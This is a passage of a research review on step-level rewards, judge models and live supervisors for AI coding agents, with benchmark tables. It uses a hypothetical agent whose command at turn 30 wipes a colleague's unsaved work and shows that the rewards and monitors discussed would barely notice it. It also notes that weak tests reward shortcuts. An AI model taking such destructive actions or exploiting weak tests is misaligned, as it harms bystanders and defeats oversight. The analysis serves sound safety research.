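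GiGPO still values an action by the result of the session it came from, so a good action in a failed session gets no reward. *Beyond Trajectory-Level Attribution* (Cheng, He and colleagues, 2026) found that, early in training on ALFWorld, about 22% of the steps in failed sessions made progress and about 65% of the steps in successful sessions did not.

Their method, GraphGPO, merges all the sessions on a task into one graph, where each distinct state is a point and each action is an arrow between points. For every state, the program finds the smallest number of steps $d$ to success along any route that some agent took, even if the route combines parts of several sessions. An action that leads to state $s'$ then earns

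$$R^G=\omega^{\,d(s')+1}$$

where $\omega$ is between 0 and 1, so actions that lead closer to success earn more. The program compares each action with the others taken from the same state. If an agent reaches a promising state quickly and then fails, its early actions can still get credit when another session succeeded from that state.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, GraphGPO reached 95.3% on ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 94.3% for GiGPO and 83.3% for GRPO. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a smaller model that works from images reached 87.0% with GraphGPO, 76.9% with GiGPO and 67.1% with GRPO. The ALFWorld lead over GiGPO is not convincing, because GRPO's score on that benchmark differed by almost six points between the two papers, even though both used the same 7-billion-parameter model.

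Coding agents rarely return to exactly the same state. *Self-Credit* (2026) makes the same point about open-ended environments, and matches turns by the information they retrieved rather than by exact state. To use GiGPO and GraphGPO on code, Cui and colleagues had to define states much more coarsely. They counted two states as equal if the same number of originally failing tests passed, the same number of other tests passed, and the agent had found and read the same relevant files. Two partial repairs could therefore count as the same state even if they fixed different parts of the bug.

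### Results on bug repair

For bug repair, Cui and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with 9 billion parameters, on 1,952 Python tasks with 16 sessions per task. They tested the trained agents on SWE-bench Verified and the public part of SWE-Bench Pro, with four attempts per task and at most 200 turns per attempt. All methods used the same base model, training data and harness. Besides GRPO and the state-matching methods, the comparison included gated rewards, which give credit for good tool use only if the final result is good enough, and SWE-TRACE, in which a judge model scores sessions with a rubric.

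| Method | SWE-bench Verified | Turns | SWE-Bench Pro | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained base | 53.6% | 79.6 | 30.8% | 85.8 |
| GRPO | 58.2% | 113.5 | 33.9% | 111.6 |
| Gated rewards | 57.9% | 107.4 | 34.1% | 114.1 |
| GiGPO | 58.4% | 93.5 | 34.7% | 91.2 |
| GraphGPO | 59.9% | 91.4 | 35.1% | 89.7 |
| SWE-TRACE | 60.5% | 117.3 | 36.6% | 120.6 |
| SWE-MILE | 63.8% | 81.8 | 39.3% | 78.4 |

SWE-MILE scored 10.2 points higher than the base model on SWE-bench Verified, more than twice GRPO's gain. On SWE-Bench Pro, SWE-MILE gained 8.5 points and GRPO gained 3.1. GRPO also made sessions about 40% longer on SWE-bench Verified, while SWE-MILE barely changed their length.

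The state-matching methods, GiGPO and GraphGPO, had access to the same intermediate test results and list of relevant files as SWE-MILE, so their weaker scores don't come from a lack of information. They use the measurements only to decide which states match, while SWE-MILE uses them directly as a reward. But Cui and colleagues designed the coarse matching rule themselves, and the methods' original developers might have adapted them better. Cui and colleagues also reimplemented SWE-TRACE and the gated rewards, because the original code was not available.

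The researchers then removed parts of SWE-MILE one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 63.8% | 39.3% |
| GRPO's advantage in place of RLOO | 62.7% | 38.2% |
| Command line as the only working tool | 62.2% | 38.6% |
| No reward for finding files | 62.0% | 38.0% |
| No backward credit | 61.4% | 38.3% |
| No reward for test status | 60.7% | 35.8% |
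| Neither potential | 59.4% | 34.7% |

The version without either potential is a fairer baseline than GRPO because it shares the rest of SWE-MILE's training setup. Compared with that version, the step rewards added 4.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.6 on SWE-Bench Pro. Rewarding test status helped more than rewarding finding files, as expected, since test status is so close to the final measure of success.

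The two versions in this comparison also differed in how they rewarded sessions that passed but ran into the turn or context limit. SWE-MILE reduced the reward according to how long the agent had kept working after the tests first passed, while the version without potentials gave a flat 0.6. This may have given the agent trained with SWE-MILE a separate incentive to finish promptly, which could have affected session length.

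Cui and colleagues also give no error margins, so the order of versions that differ by a point or less is uncertain. They tested checkpoints every five training steps and reported the best one for each method, which probably inflates the scores of all the trained agents somewhat. The scores also don't show how many sessions the agents needed to reach that level.

The base score depends heavily on the harness. In *TreeFlex* (2026), the same Qwen3.5-9B model solved 31.7% of SWE-bench Verified with one harness and 51.1% with another, before any training on the tasks. In the weaker harness, 96% of sessions ran out of context. The 19-point gap is almost twice SWE-MILE's improvement, so changing the harness can matter more than changing the reward.

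Raising the weight of either potential first improved scores and then lowered them on both benchmarks, with a steeper decline for test status. Cui and colleagues suggest that strong process rewards suppress exploration. The missing guarantee could also explain the decline, because larger weights increase the incentive to make partial repairs and avoid temporary breakage. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

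SWE-MILE also did not use step rewards where they might have helped most, on tasks where every session failed. The training program discarded every task on which all 16 sessions passed or all 16 failed, although the potentials could have distinguished better failures from worse ones. At a pass rate of 5%, about 44% of groups of 16 sessions contain only failures. The experiment therefore does not show whether measured progress can teach an agent to solve tasks that it initially never solves.

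### Building whole repositories

In a second set of experiments, agents wrote complete software packages from a specification, usually starting from an empty repository. The grader runs hundreds or thousands of tests, so one more passing test would hardly change the pass rate. Cui and colleagues used the number of passing tests as the potential instead. They dropped the reward for finding files and limited how much one edit could earn or lose:

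$$r_t=0.1\cdot\mathrm{clip}\left(\Phi^{\text{veri}}_t-\Phi^{\text{veri}}_{t-1},\,-6,\,3\right)$$

The function "clip" replaces values below −6 with −6 and values above 3 with 3. An edit that makes 40 more tests pass therefore earns the same 0.3 as one that makes three more pass.

These limits break the cancellation that the theorem relies on. An agent that broke ten tests in one edit would lose 0.6. If it then repaired three tests in each of three edits and the last test in a fourth, it would earn 1.0 and finish 0.4 ahead. Training would still discourage the turn that broke the tests, because backward credit from the four repairs would return at most about 0.16 to that turn, less than the 0.6 it lost.

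These experiments used Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a larger relative of the bug-repair model. On NL2Repo-Bench, a set of 104 such tasks, SWE-MILE scored 33.1, compared with 28.0 for GRPO and 25.7 for the untrained base. On the 50 tasks of Doc2Repo, a second benchmark, SWE-MILE scored 54.7, GRPO 51.3 and the base 48.4. SWE-MILE's sessions were again shorter than GRPO's, with 90 turns instead of 124 on NL2Repo-Bench.

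Measuring progress took far longer here. One test run lasted about five minutes and the average session needed 27 of them, so testing took well over two hours per session, while the agent worked for only about half an hour. To keep up, the researchers ran four shadow sandboxes for each session and tested consecutive edits to the same files together, dividing the reward equally among them. The test runs had finished in only 35% of cases by the end of the session, but in 96% by the end of the whole batch. That delay does no harm in training, but would be too long for a supervisor who wanted to stop an agent after a harmful edit.

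### Replaying a decision

Potentials show that something improved at a turn, but they don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, measured this directly, with a simple version of the branching experiment that Zhang describes. The training program picks up to four turns in a session, mostly ones where the model was uncertain and was about to change something. It restores the sandbox to the moment before each turn, makes the agent choose a different action, and lets it continue to the end. The advantage of the original action is the difference between the two final results:

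$$\hat A_t=R(\tau)-R(\tilde\tau_t)$$

where $\tau$ is the original session and $\tilde\tau_t$ the alternative one. With pass-or-fail rewards, this can only be 1, 0 or −1. If the original session passed and the alternative failed, the original action gets +1, even if the alternative failed because of an unrelated mistake 20 turns later. Averaged over many sessions, such accidents cancel, but each single estimate is very noisy.

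Li and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way. It solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.4% for GRPO after the same number of ordinary sessions. The replays raised the computing time from 188 to 321 GPU-hours. With the same 321 GPU-hours, GRPO solved only 36.7%, so the extra computation alone does not explain the gain.

Unlike SWE-MILE, this method needs only the final verdict and no list of relevant files. The tasks must behave the same way every time, so Li and colleagues filtered their training tasks by running each one three times. The scores are not comparable with SWE-MILE's, because the two studies used different models and harnesses.

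### Blind spots and borrowed answers

All these rewards depend on the quality of the tests. If a weak test let a patch skip the required work, as in the database task from the SWE-ABS audit, SWE-MILE would reward the agent at the turn where it found the shortcut. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the potential also counts a trivial test as much as an important one in the same category. The harness also needs separate software to read each programming language's test results.

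Rewards based on test results miss damage that no test covers. The command at turn 30 that wiped a colleague's unsaved work would not change any test result, so its direct reward would be zero. If the agent fixed two tests at turn 41, the destructive command would receive about 0.006 of backward credit, plus the positive outcome advantage if the session passed. Shorter sessions give a reviewer less to read, but Cui and colleagues did not test whether people could follow them more easily or find more faults in them.

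The trained models are also far weaker than the best ones. In the same results tables, Claude Opus 5 scores 96.0% on SWE-bench Verified, 79.2% on SWE-Bench Pro and 75.3 on NL2Repo-Bench, compared with 63.8%, 39.3% and 33.1 for SWE-MILE. A small model leaves many repairs half finished, so training has plenty of partial progress to reward. A model that already passes almost every training task would leave fewer half-finished repairs, and testing whether the method still helps would require harder tasks.

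SWE-MILE also uses the tests that will grade the finished work and, for bug repairs, the files that the reference solution changed. Outside training, a new bug report usually comes with neither. A harness could still run the project's existing tests after every edit and warn a supervisor when one breaks, but it could not measure how much of the new bug the agent had fixed.

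## Experiments with models that score unfinished work

A judge model scores a session by reading it, so it does not need the tests that SWE-MILE requires, although developers often use test results to prepare the judge. If the session has not ended, the judge must give a value estimate, which here means the agent's chance of success from that point. Developers can use these estimates to assign turn-level credit and to choose which of several unfinished attempts to continue.

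### Continuations and critics

The most direct way to score an unfinished session is to have the agent finish it $K$ times from the same point. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) gives two versions of this Monte Carlo method. The soft estimate is the share of continuations that succeed, and the hard estimate is 1 if at least one succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Neither is practical for long sessions. With eight continuations and a true chance of 50%, the soft estimate has a standard error of about 18 percentage points, which is too large to reliably distinguish 50% from 60%. Running eight continuations after each of the first 79 turns of the bug repair would take about 25,000 extra turns, more than 300 times the length of the original session. *ProAct* (2026) avoids a similar amount of computation in games by finishing each continuation with random moves. This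 allows over 1,000 continuations of the puzzle 2048 in under three seconds, but random commands would almost never repair a bug.

The alternative is a critic trained on past sessions. *AgentPRM* (2025), for example, trains a model to predict the chance of success after each action. Scoring then takes one reading instead of many continuations, but the critic is difficult to train. *One to More, More to One* (2026) points out that success or failure is known only after a long series of tool calls, and that a critic must score very different intermediate situations. A critic trained alongside an agent must also adapt as the agent's behaviour changes. *Orchard* (2026) instead trains its value model on sessions from earlier agents, but the model must then score an agent it was not trained on.

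*Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested one such critic on unfamiliar agents. The OpenHands Critic, trained on other agents' coding sessions, read the first 20 to 80 turns of eight attempts at each SWE-bench Verified task and picked one attempt. Its picks were little or no better than random ones. With Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra as the agent, they solved between 57.8% and 60.4% of the tasks, compared with 58.6% for a random pick. With Qwen 3.6 27B, they solved between 63.4% and 64.6%, compared with 64.5%.

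### Judges of finished sessions

Finished sessions are easier to judge than unfinished ones. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to read a whole session and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the agent had solved the task. The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". When the model chose among 32 attempts by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, the share of solved tasks rose from 51.6% to 62.0%. Its AUC on those attempts was 0.78, but this figure compares sessions across different tasks, so it may partly reflect an ability to recognize easy tasks.

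A judge that is good at selecting sessions can still be a bad source of rewards. Shum and colleagues compared two early judges that improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 percentage points. Training with the first went smoothly, but training with the second collapsed. The second judge's AUC was 0.095 lower, and its scores were about three times as far from actual success rates. Selection only requires the judge to rank a good session first, but reinforcement learning uses the score of every session. In a later experiment, an agent trained with SWE-RM's score added to the test result solved 54.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for an agent trained with test results alone.

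The judge also needs a context window long enough to fit the session. A version limited to 32,000 tokens could score only 12.5% of the sessions, while one with a 256,000-token limit could score all of them.

In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026), an expert agent explores the repository and writes a checklist for the task, and a judge then scores each proposed patch against it without running tests. Choosing patches by these scores raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved by at least 3.5 percentage points over the best rival method tested.

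### What the first turns reveal

Early in a session, a score can look accurate because it reflects how hard the task is, even if it doesn't reflect how well the attempt is going. GRPO compares sessions on the same task, so information about the task's difficulty doesn't distinguish between them.

In *Continue or Restart?*, Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026) separated the two abilities using 147,002 recorded coding sessions. To show the difference, they predicted each session's result from the success rate of other attempts at the same task. These predictions had an AUC of 0.97 across all sessions, but exactly 0.50, or chance, when comparing attempts at the same task.

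After reading 20,000 tokens of a session, a monitor based on counts of actions such as searches, edits and test runs had a within-task AUC of about 0.50, and so did a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. By then, the agents had already run a test in most sessions in the main dataset and had edited code in about a third. The count-based monitor reached 0.54 at 40,000 tokens and 0.56 at 60,000, when only 23% of the sessions were still running.

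These monitors were small, and the language model could read only about 4,000 tokens at a time, so a stronger judge might find more. But even at the end of a session, the overlap between the agent's edits and the human solution gave a within-task AUC of only 0.62.

Using unreliable early scores to decide when to stop an attempt hurts performance. Srinivasan and colleagues replayed the records with a limit of 75,000 tokens per task and restarted the attempts that looked worst at 20,000 tokens. In one setup, restarting solved 20.7% of tasks, while continuing solved 28.7% and used slightly fewer tokens. Continuing was also better in the other three setups, because each restart threw away the exploration already done.

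An apparent exception is *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026), which found that agents that read code before editing it succeed more often than agents that start patching immediately, and that this difference is visible within ten steps. But it also found that each agent tends to keep the same strategy whatever the task. The first steps may therefore help to compare agents but not to rank one agent's attempts.

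Completed attempts at the same task may provide the missing reference point. In *Divergent Paths*, Gill, Gogia and Guzmán (2026) built a predictor that compares a new session with a few passing and failing sessions on that task. On finished sessions in customer service, function calling and medical diagnosis, its within-task AUC ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. A version for unfinished sessions can abstain when it is unsure. In GRPO training on customer-service tasks, the researchers stopped each session once the predictor was confident and used that prediction as the reward. This cut computation by up to 47.3% while final performance stayed similar. They did not test coding agents, whose early turns may reveal less about the outcome.

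### Rubrics in SWE-TRACE

In *SWE-TRACE*, Han, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a judge to score coding sessions against a rubric written for each task. The language model MiniMax 2.5 wrote the first rubrics from the bug report, the repository and other information about the task. A criterion could name the functions the agent should find, the kind of change it should make, a wasteful habit to avoid or a reasonable number of steps. The researchers then used these rubrics to train a model that writes new ones.

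The judge learned from pairs of finished sessions. In some pairs, one session had passed the tests and the other had failed. In others, both were plausible, and MiniMax 2.5 preferred the one that followed the rubric better. If $s^+$ and $s^-$ are the judge's scores for the better and worse sessions, training minimized

$$-\log\sigma(s^+-s^-)$$

where $\sigma$ turns the difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the better session's score rises above the other's.

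Han and colleagues call this judge a process reward model, but during reinforcement learning it gives one score $s$ to each finished session. The score joins the test result as follows:

$$R=\begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests fail}\\ \gamma+(1-\gamma)\,s & \text{if the tests pass}\end{cases}$$

with $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 1. If $\gamma$ were 0.7, failing sessions would earn between 0 and 0.3 and passing ones between 0.7 and 1. However well a failing session scored on the rubric, it could never earn more than a passing one.

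This protection has no effect in a group where every session fails. Suppose four of eight failing sessions score 0.2 on the rubric and four score 0.4. With $\gamma=0.7$, their rewards are 0.06 and 0.12. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so the advantages are −1 and +1, and any other $\gamma$ would give the same result. The rubric lets the agent learn from tasks it never solves, but on those tasks the judge alone determines the direction of the update. Every turn in a session still gets the same advantage.

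In the researchers' own experiments, a 30-billion-parameter agent trained with the rubric reward solved 63.5% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, compared with 61.1% when trained on test results alone. A 4-billion-parameter agent improved from 36.2% to 38.9%. Both used about 10% fewer tokens per task, possibly just because the criteria discourage long sessions. Cui and colleagues found a similar gain over GRPO. Using cleaner example sessions before reinforcement learning had helped the larger agent slightly more than the rubric reward did, raising its score from 56.4% to 59.2%.

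SWE-TRACE scores unfinished work only after training, when the agent is in use. At each turn, the agent proposes several actions, and the judge scores the session so far with each proposal added. In the fastest version, the harness carries out only the highest-scoring action. For the larger agent, the results were:

| Method | Tasks solved | Minutes per task | Executions per task |
|---|---|---|---|
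| One ordinary session | 63.5% | 22.4 | 70 |
| Several complete sessions, then a choice | 69.9% | 63.8 | 392 |
| Judge guides each action | 71.2% | 36.5 | 128 |

The 7.7-point gain over an ordinary session is much larger than the gain from the rubric reward in training. This suggests that a judge trained on finished sessions can be useful at intermediate turns. It does not show that the judge can forecast success, because rejecting obviously wasteful actions might alone produce the gain. The smaller agent gained only 1.8 points.

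A judge can also divide credit among the turns of a session. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, used a strong model to score every step of finished sessions in which an agent repaired compilation errors. In a successful session, a step with twice the average score got twice the usual update. In an unsuccessful session, low-scoring steps were penalized more. Adding the step scores raised accuracy from 48% to 53% and cut the average session from 23.5 steps to 17.0. The judge had a reference repair to compare against, which a supervisor of new work would not have.

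### Comparing unfinished sessions side by side

Yao and colleagues' own method, Contextual Early Reward, judges unfinished sessions in groups. All sessions in a group attempt the same task and have run for the same number of turns. The rubric is specific to the task, and the judge must cite evidence from the session for each criterion. For one Django bug, a criterion requires the agent to have run code that exposes the faulty database query. The score is a weighted average:

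$$s(h_t)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,r_k(h_t)}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where $h_t$ is the session up to turn $t$, $r_k(h_t)$ measures how well it meets criterion $k$, and $w_k$ is that criterion's weight.

The scores don't have to equal the true chances of success. Suppose three half-done repairs have chances of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, and the judge gives them 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5. Every score is 0.3 too high, but subtracting the group's average still gives the correct advantages of +0.2, 0 and −0.2. If the scores were 0.9, 0.5 and 0.45, the gaps would be wrong, but the judge would still select the repair most likely to succeed.

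A correct ranking is enough for selection, but training also depends on the gaps between scores. Yao and colleagues show that the update is a sum over pairs of sessions, with each pair weighted by its difference in scores. A correct ranking gives every weight the right sign, but not necessarily the right size. As with a critic's value estimates, random errors average out over many groups, but systematic errors do not.

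### Choosing among eight attempts

When choosing among competing sessions, the judge has no test results for the current task. It reads the sessions, then writes the rubric using lessons from earlier tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, wrote these lessons by studying groups in which the judge had ranked most pairs wrongly. The researchers kept a lesson only if it improved the judge's ranking of that group.

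The agent starts with eight attempts of 20 turns each. The judge scores them, writes extra criteria to break ties, and keeps several of the best. The agent then produces eight 20-turn continuations of those, and the process repeats until it reaches a set number of turns. Finally, the agent completes the best attempt. On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the chosen attempts succeeded at these rates:

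| How the attempt was chosen | Nemotron 3 Ultra | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 58.6% | 64.5% |
| SWE-RM, after completion | 61.6% | 67.6% |
| Agentic Rubrics, after completion | 62.8% | 65.6% |
| Rubrics based on a comparison of the attempts, after completion | 63.4% | 69.4% |
| Contextual Early Reward, after 20 turns | 64.8% | 68.6% |
| Contextual Early Reward, after 60 turns | 67.6% | 71.4% |
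| Perfect choice among eight complete attempts | 76.2% | 78.6% |

On Nemotron, the 60-turn version scored 4.2 percentage points higher than the best rival and used about 65% fewer tokens. That lead came from both better scoring and a better search, because the rival methods chose among eight independent attempts, while Contextual Early Reward could put more work into promising ones. The 20-turn version doesn't search repeatedly, so it tests early scoring more directly. It scored 1.4 points higher than the best rival on Nemotron and 0.8 points lower on Qwen.

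Many of the sessions had also already finished. By turn 60, at least one candidate had submitted its work on 312 of the 500 Nemotron tasks. On the other 188, Contextual Early Reward chose successful attempts 50.5% of the time, compared with 48.4% for the best rival. Yao and colleagues give no error margins for these selection results because repeating the experiment would have cost too much.

Comparing attempts within a group seems to matter a great deal. On a sample of 100 tasks, making the judge write and apply a separate rubric for each attempt lowered average success by 4.0 points on Nemotron and 3.0 on Qwen. Lessons from earlier tasks helped less, and more than half of those the judge retrieved came from the same repository as the new task, so their value on an unfamiliar project is less certain. Lessons from Qwen's sessions improved results for Nemotron, the weaker agent here, by 1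 to 2 points, but lessons from Nemotron's sessions lowered Qwen's results by 5 to 7 points.

### Training on the first 40 turns

The training version uses tests only in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol compared earlier sessions on each task with their test results and wrote a rubric that distinguished good beginnings from bad ones. A search program then adjusted the weights to better match the test results, raising agreement from 66.4% to 72.9% on held-out pairs of sessions. These pairs involved the same sessions as the pairs used for the adjustment, so they were not a fully independent check.

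During training, each session stops at turn 40 and a cheaper judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, scores it. The judge can abstain if the eight sessions in a group look too similar to rank. The program also discards a group if the scores vary too little:

$$\Delta=\frac{\sum_k w_k\left(\max_i r_{ik}-\min_i r_{ik}\right)}{\sum_k w_k}<0.18$$

where $r_{ik}$ is session $i$'s score on criterion $k$. Suppose a rubric for the bug repair has two criteria with weights 2 and 1. If all eight sessions score the same on the first and differ by at most 0.25 on the second, $\Delta$ is about 0.08, and the program draws a new group. Without this rule, training could treat small random differences between scores as real differences in quality.

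Yao and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 9B on three splits of SWE-bench Verified, each with 250 training tasks and 200 test tasks. They compared their method with TMax, an existing training recipe that uses test results. A variant, TMax-40, also completes every session and runs the tests, but updates the agent only on its first 40 turns.

| Training | Test tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 44.5% |
| TMax, full sessions | 49.7% |
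| TMax-40 | 49.8% |
| Contextual Early Reward | 51.6% |

Contextual Early Reward used 52.7% fewer tokens during training, including those the judge used. That figure does not count the earlier sessions or the work of writing the rubrics. The 1.9-point lead is uncertain because the error margins, about one point in each direction, come from repeated testing, not repeated training. TMax's reward was the share of tests passed, which was a weak reward for coding agents in CodeLift's experiments, so a stronger test-based method might close the gap.

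Part of the saving came from using more of the groups. TMax discarded 34.3% of its groups because all eight sessions earned the same reward, while Contextual Early Reward discarded 9.9%. When the researchers ran Contextual Early Reward's sessions to completion for analysis, 43.8% of the groups had eight passes or eight failures, but the judge's scores had differed enough within most of those groups to train on them.

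The judge needed more of the session than the agent's initial exploration. On one of the three splits, stopping at turn 10 or 20 produced agents that solved about 48% of the test tasks, compared with 49.8% for turn 30 and 52.7% for turn 40. In sample sessions, the median agent made its first edit at turn 22 and started checking its work at turn 28.

### Sixty-one per cent agreement

The rubric scores often disagreed with the tests. Yao and colleagues examined 21,938 pairs of sessions in which one did better on the tests. The judge gave that session the higher rubric score in only 60.9% of pairs, with averages ranging from 53.9% to 70.1% over the course of training. Yet the rubric-trained agent did at least as well as the one trained on tests.

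This agreement rate is a within-task AUC, except in how it treats ties. It was 0.61, well above the 0.50 to 0.56 that Srinivasan and colleagues' small monitors achieved on unfinished sessions, although the agents and tasks differed. The judge's rubrics also came from earlier results on the same tasks, an advantage those monitors lacked.

Even a perfect judge of unfinished work would often disagree with the tests, because much can still happen after turn 40. If two sessions have chances of success $p$ and $q$, and exactly one of them passes, the probability that it is the first is

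$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}$$

If two sessions have a 55% and a 45% chance of passing and only one passes, it is the better session only about 60% of the time. With chances of 90% and 10%, this rises to 99%. An agreement rate of 61% could therefore come from a perfect judge comparing closely matched sessions or a poor judge comparing very different ones.

Yao and colleagues suggest three sources of disagreement: mistakes by the judge, good work that the tests miss, and events after the cutoff. It is also possible that task-specific accuracy matters little. A small model might benefit from any reward for sound habits, such as checking its edits, and 250 tasks may be too few for a more accurate reward to show its worth. These explanations can all be partly true, but experiments could separate them:

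| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge makes random mistakes that average out | Score each session with several independent judges and combine the scores | Agreement with the tests rises clearly |
| Luck after turn 40 decides many results | Finish both sessions of a disputed pair many times from turn 40 | The session that the judge ranked higher passes more often |
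| The tests miss good work | Let maintainers review disputed pairs without seeing either score | They prefer the change that the judge ranked higher |
| General good habits are enough | Train with one generic rubric for all tasks | The agent improves about as much |

Running repeated continuations would take a lot of compute, but checking a few hundred disputed pairs would require far fewer continuations than scoring every turn. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) uses a similar procedure to test models that cannot yet complete coding tasks alone. It gives each model a successful agent's session up to a decisive step and checks whether any of $K$ continuations solves the task.

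Until someone runs such experiments, the similar training results don't show that rubrics can replace tests. Test results shaped every rubric, so a flaw in the tests could carry over into the scores.

### From ranking to supervision

Contextual Early Reward is poorly suited to judging whether a single session is going well, which is what a supervisor usually needs to know. Yao and colleagues used it to score 500 single sessions every ten turns, without a group for comparison. The average score rose from 0.43 at turn 10 to 0.85 at turn 100, although the sessions' final results were the same throughout. The judge's confidence increased as the sessions grew longer, while its predictions became much less accurate. A rise in the score between two turns is therefore not evidence of progress, and the researchers conclude that the method cannot yet serve as a general process reward.

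The rubrics are easier for people to check than a single number, because each criterion comes with evidence from the session. But they cover little beyond the repair itself. Criteria about security, performance and similar risks carried about 0.3% of the total weight, and those about safe intermediate edits and a clean workspace carried about 1.3%, so the command that wiped a colleague's unsaved work at turn 30 might not have affected the score.

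## Controlled trials of feedback during a session

A supervisor can also send feedback to the agent while the agent is still working. The agent can then change course, so the feedback affects the current session as well as later training. In the trials so far, the supervisor has been a large or small language model, a formula, or a person.

### Advice every five turns

*When Agents Go Astray* (Gandhi, Tsay and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-PRM, an early system of this kind. Every five turns, a language model reads the agent's most recent turns, looks for inefficient behaviour and writes corrective advice. The behaviours it looks for include redundant exploration, loops of repeated tool calls and failure to stop, according to *Wink* (Nanda, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a study of a similar system at Meta.

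Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, compared this arrangement with several others. They had no runnable version of SWE-PRM, so they built the closest equivalent they could, an advisor that reviews the session every five turns. They suspected that a model asked to diagnose and correct a session tends to find a problem even when there is none.

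Their own system, LIVEPLAN, therefore separates detection from advice. Fixed rules detect loops, skipped stages such as testing, and long stretches in one stage. When a rule fires, a language model reads the recent turns and recommends a next step. If the agent is about to do something serious, such as submit an untested change, the harness blocks the action. For milder problems, it lets the action run and adds the advice afterwards.

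The researchers tested three agents on the Python tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received advice from GPT-5.2-Codex, and MiniMax-M2.5 received advice from the newer MiniMax-M3.

| Feedback | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.8% | 13.2% | 52.5% |
| New plan after a complete first attempt (SAGE) | 18.8% | 18.2% | 50.4% |
| Standard messages when a rule fires | 25.0% | 18.9% | 54.2% |
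| Model's advice every five turns | 28.8% | 26.1% | 54.5% |
| Model's advice when a rule fires (LIVEPLAN) | 34.1% | 28.4% | 58.0% |

Advice every five turns helped all three agents and added six to eight cents per task. LIVEPLAN helped more, mainly because it turned fewer successes into failures. Across the three agents, the five-turn advisor turned 99 failures into successes and 44 successes into failures, compared with 92 and 11 for LIVEPLAN.

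Some of these changes were due to chance. When Liu and colleagues ran the agents twice without feedback, between 12% and 20% of the tasks had different results in the two runs. On the tasks with stable results, LIVEPLAN's gains fell from 12.3, 15.2 and 5.5 percentage points to 7.2, 9.9 and 3.4, and its lead over the five-turn advisor was only 0.5 points for Gemini. Chance may not explain all of the drop in gains, since advice could matter most on tasks that an agent only sometimes solves.

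### Supervisors no stronger than the agent

Liu and colleagues always chose an advisor stronger than the agent because they reasoned that a weaker one could offer nothing the agent couldn't work out for itself. They did not test this, and their results count against it as a general rule. The standard messages improved all three agents by 1.7 to 5.8 points, even though no model generated them.

Small models can also learn to give useful advice. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model to critique unfinished sessions. The model writes several critiques of a session, the agent continues from each one, and the final results serve as the critic's rewards. A critic trained with one agent model also improved the performance of three others.

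*The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested advice from an equally strong model that had not been trained to give it, and the results were worse. Agents answered questions that required several searches. When a small critic model predicted that an agent would fail, the agent's own model wrote an explanation of what might be wrong. Qwen-3-8B answered 57.0% of the questions correctly with no intervention, 49.7% with a generic warning and 54.0% with these explanations. For MiniMax-M2.1 the figures were 64.0%, 36.7% and 24.7%. Together, the trials in this section show that a supervisor can be useful without being able to do the task itself, but they can't show how much the supervisor's strength matters because none of them varied only that.

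### How FLARE traces a failure to a turn

The supervisor in *FLARE* (2026) is a 4-billion-parameter model that guides much larger coding agents. Its training data come from finished sessions. For a failed session, an annotation program compares the agent's change with the reference solution and the failing tests, then works backwards through the turns. It keeps a turn only if there is evidence that the turn introduced, spread or reinforced the fault. The program treats the earliest such turn as the root cause.

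The program labels each turn safe, trivial or critical. It also gives each faulty turn an explanation and one or more of 16 error types, such as misread tool output or missing validation. Because the program has access to the solution, it then rewrites each explanation using only the task and the session up to that turn. Otherwise the small model would learn to cite evidence it won't have during a live session.

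Some errors are rare in naturally occurring failures, so the researchers inserted errors into successful sessions, restarted the agent several times from each insertion point, and labelled an error critical if the agent rarely recovered. In an audit of 608 annotations, reviewers found the wrong severity in 6.1% and judged 14 of the 163 critical labels to be false alarms. The live supervisor's false-alarm rate could differ, because the audit covered only the annotations.

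The supervisor reviews each completed turn while the agent prepares the next action. If it rates the turn critical, the harness discards the proposed action and the agent writes a new one using the supervisor's diagnosis. One agent had to fix a crash in Fescar, an Alibaba project, that occurred when the program tried to save an object representing an empty database value. The agent declared the object's type saveable, which addressed the error message. The supervisor pointed out that the program relied on there being only one such object, and that loading a saved copy might create a second. The agent then added a method that returns the original object.

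This design can't undo a completed action. In the bug repair, the supervisor would review the command at turn 30 only after the command had wiped the colleague's work. None of the 16 error types explicitly covers damage outside the task.

The main test used tasks that an agent had already failed once. With five attempts, a task counted as solved if any of them passed:

| New attempt | Solved with one | Solved with five |
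|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rerun from the start | 7.8% | 13.7% |
| Restart at a risky turn, no diagnosis | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Restart at the root cause, with a diagnosis | 10.9% | 16.8% |
| Live supervision | 14.1% | 19.6% |

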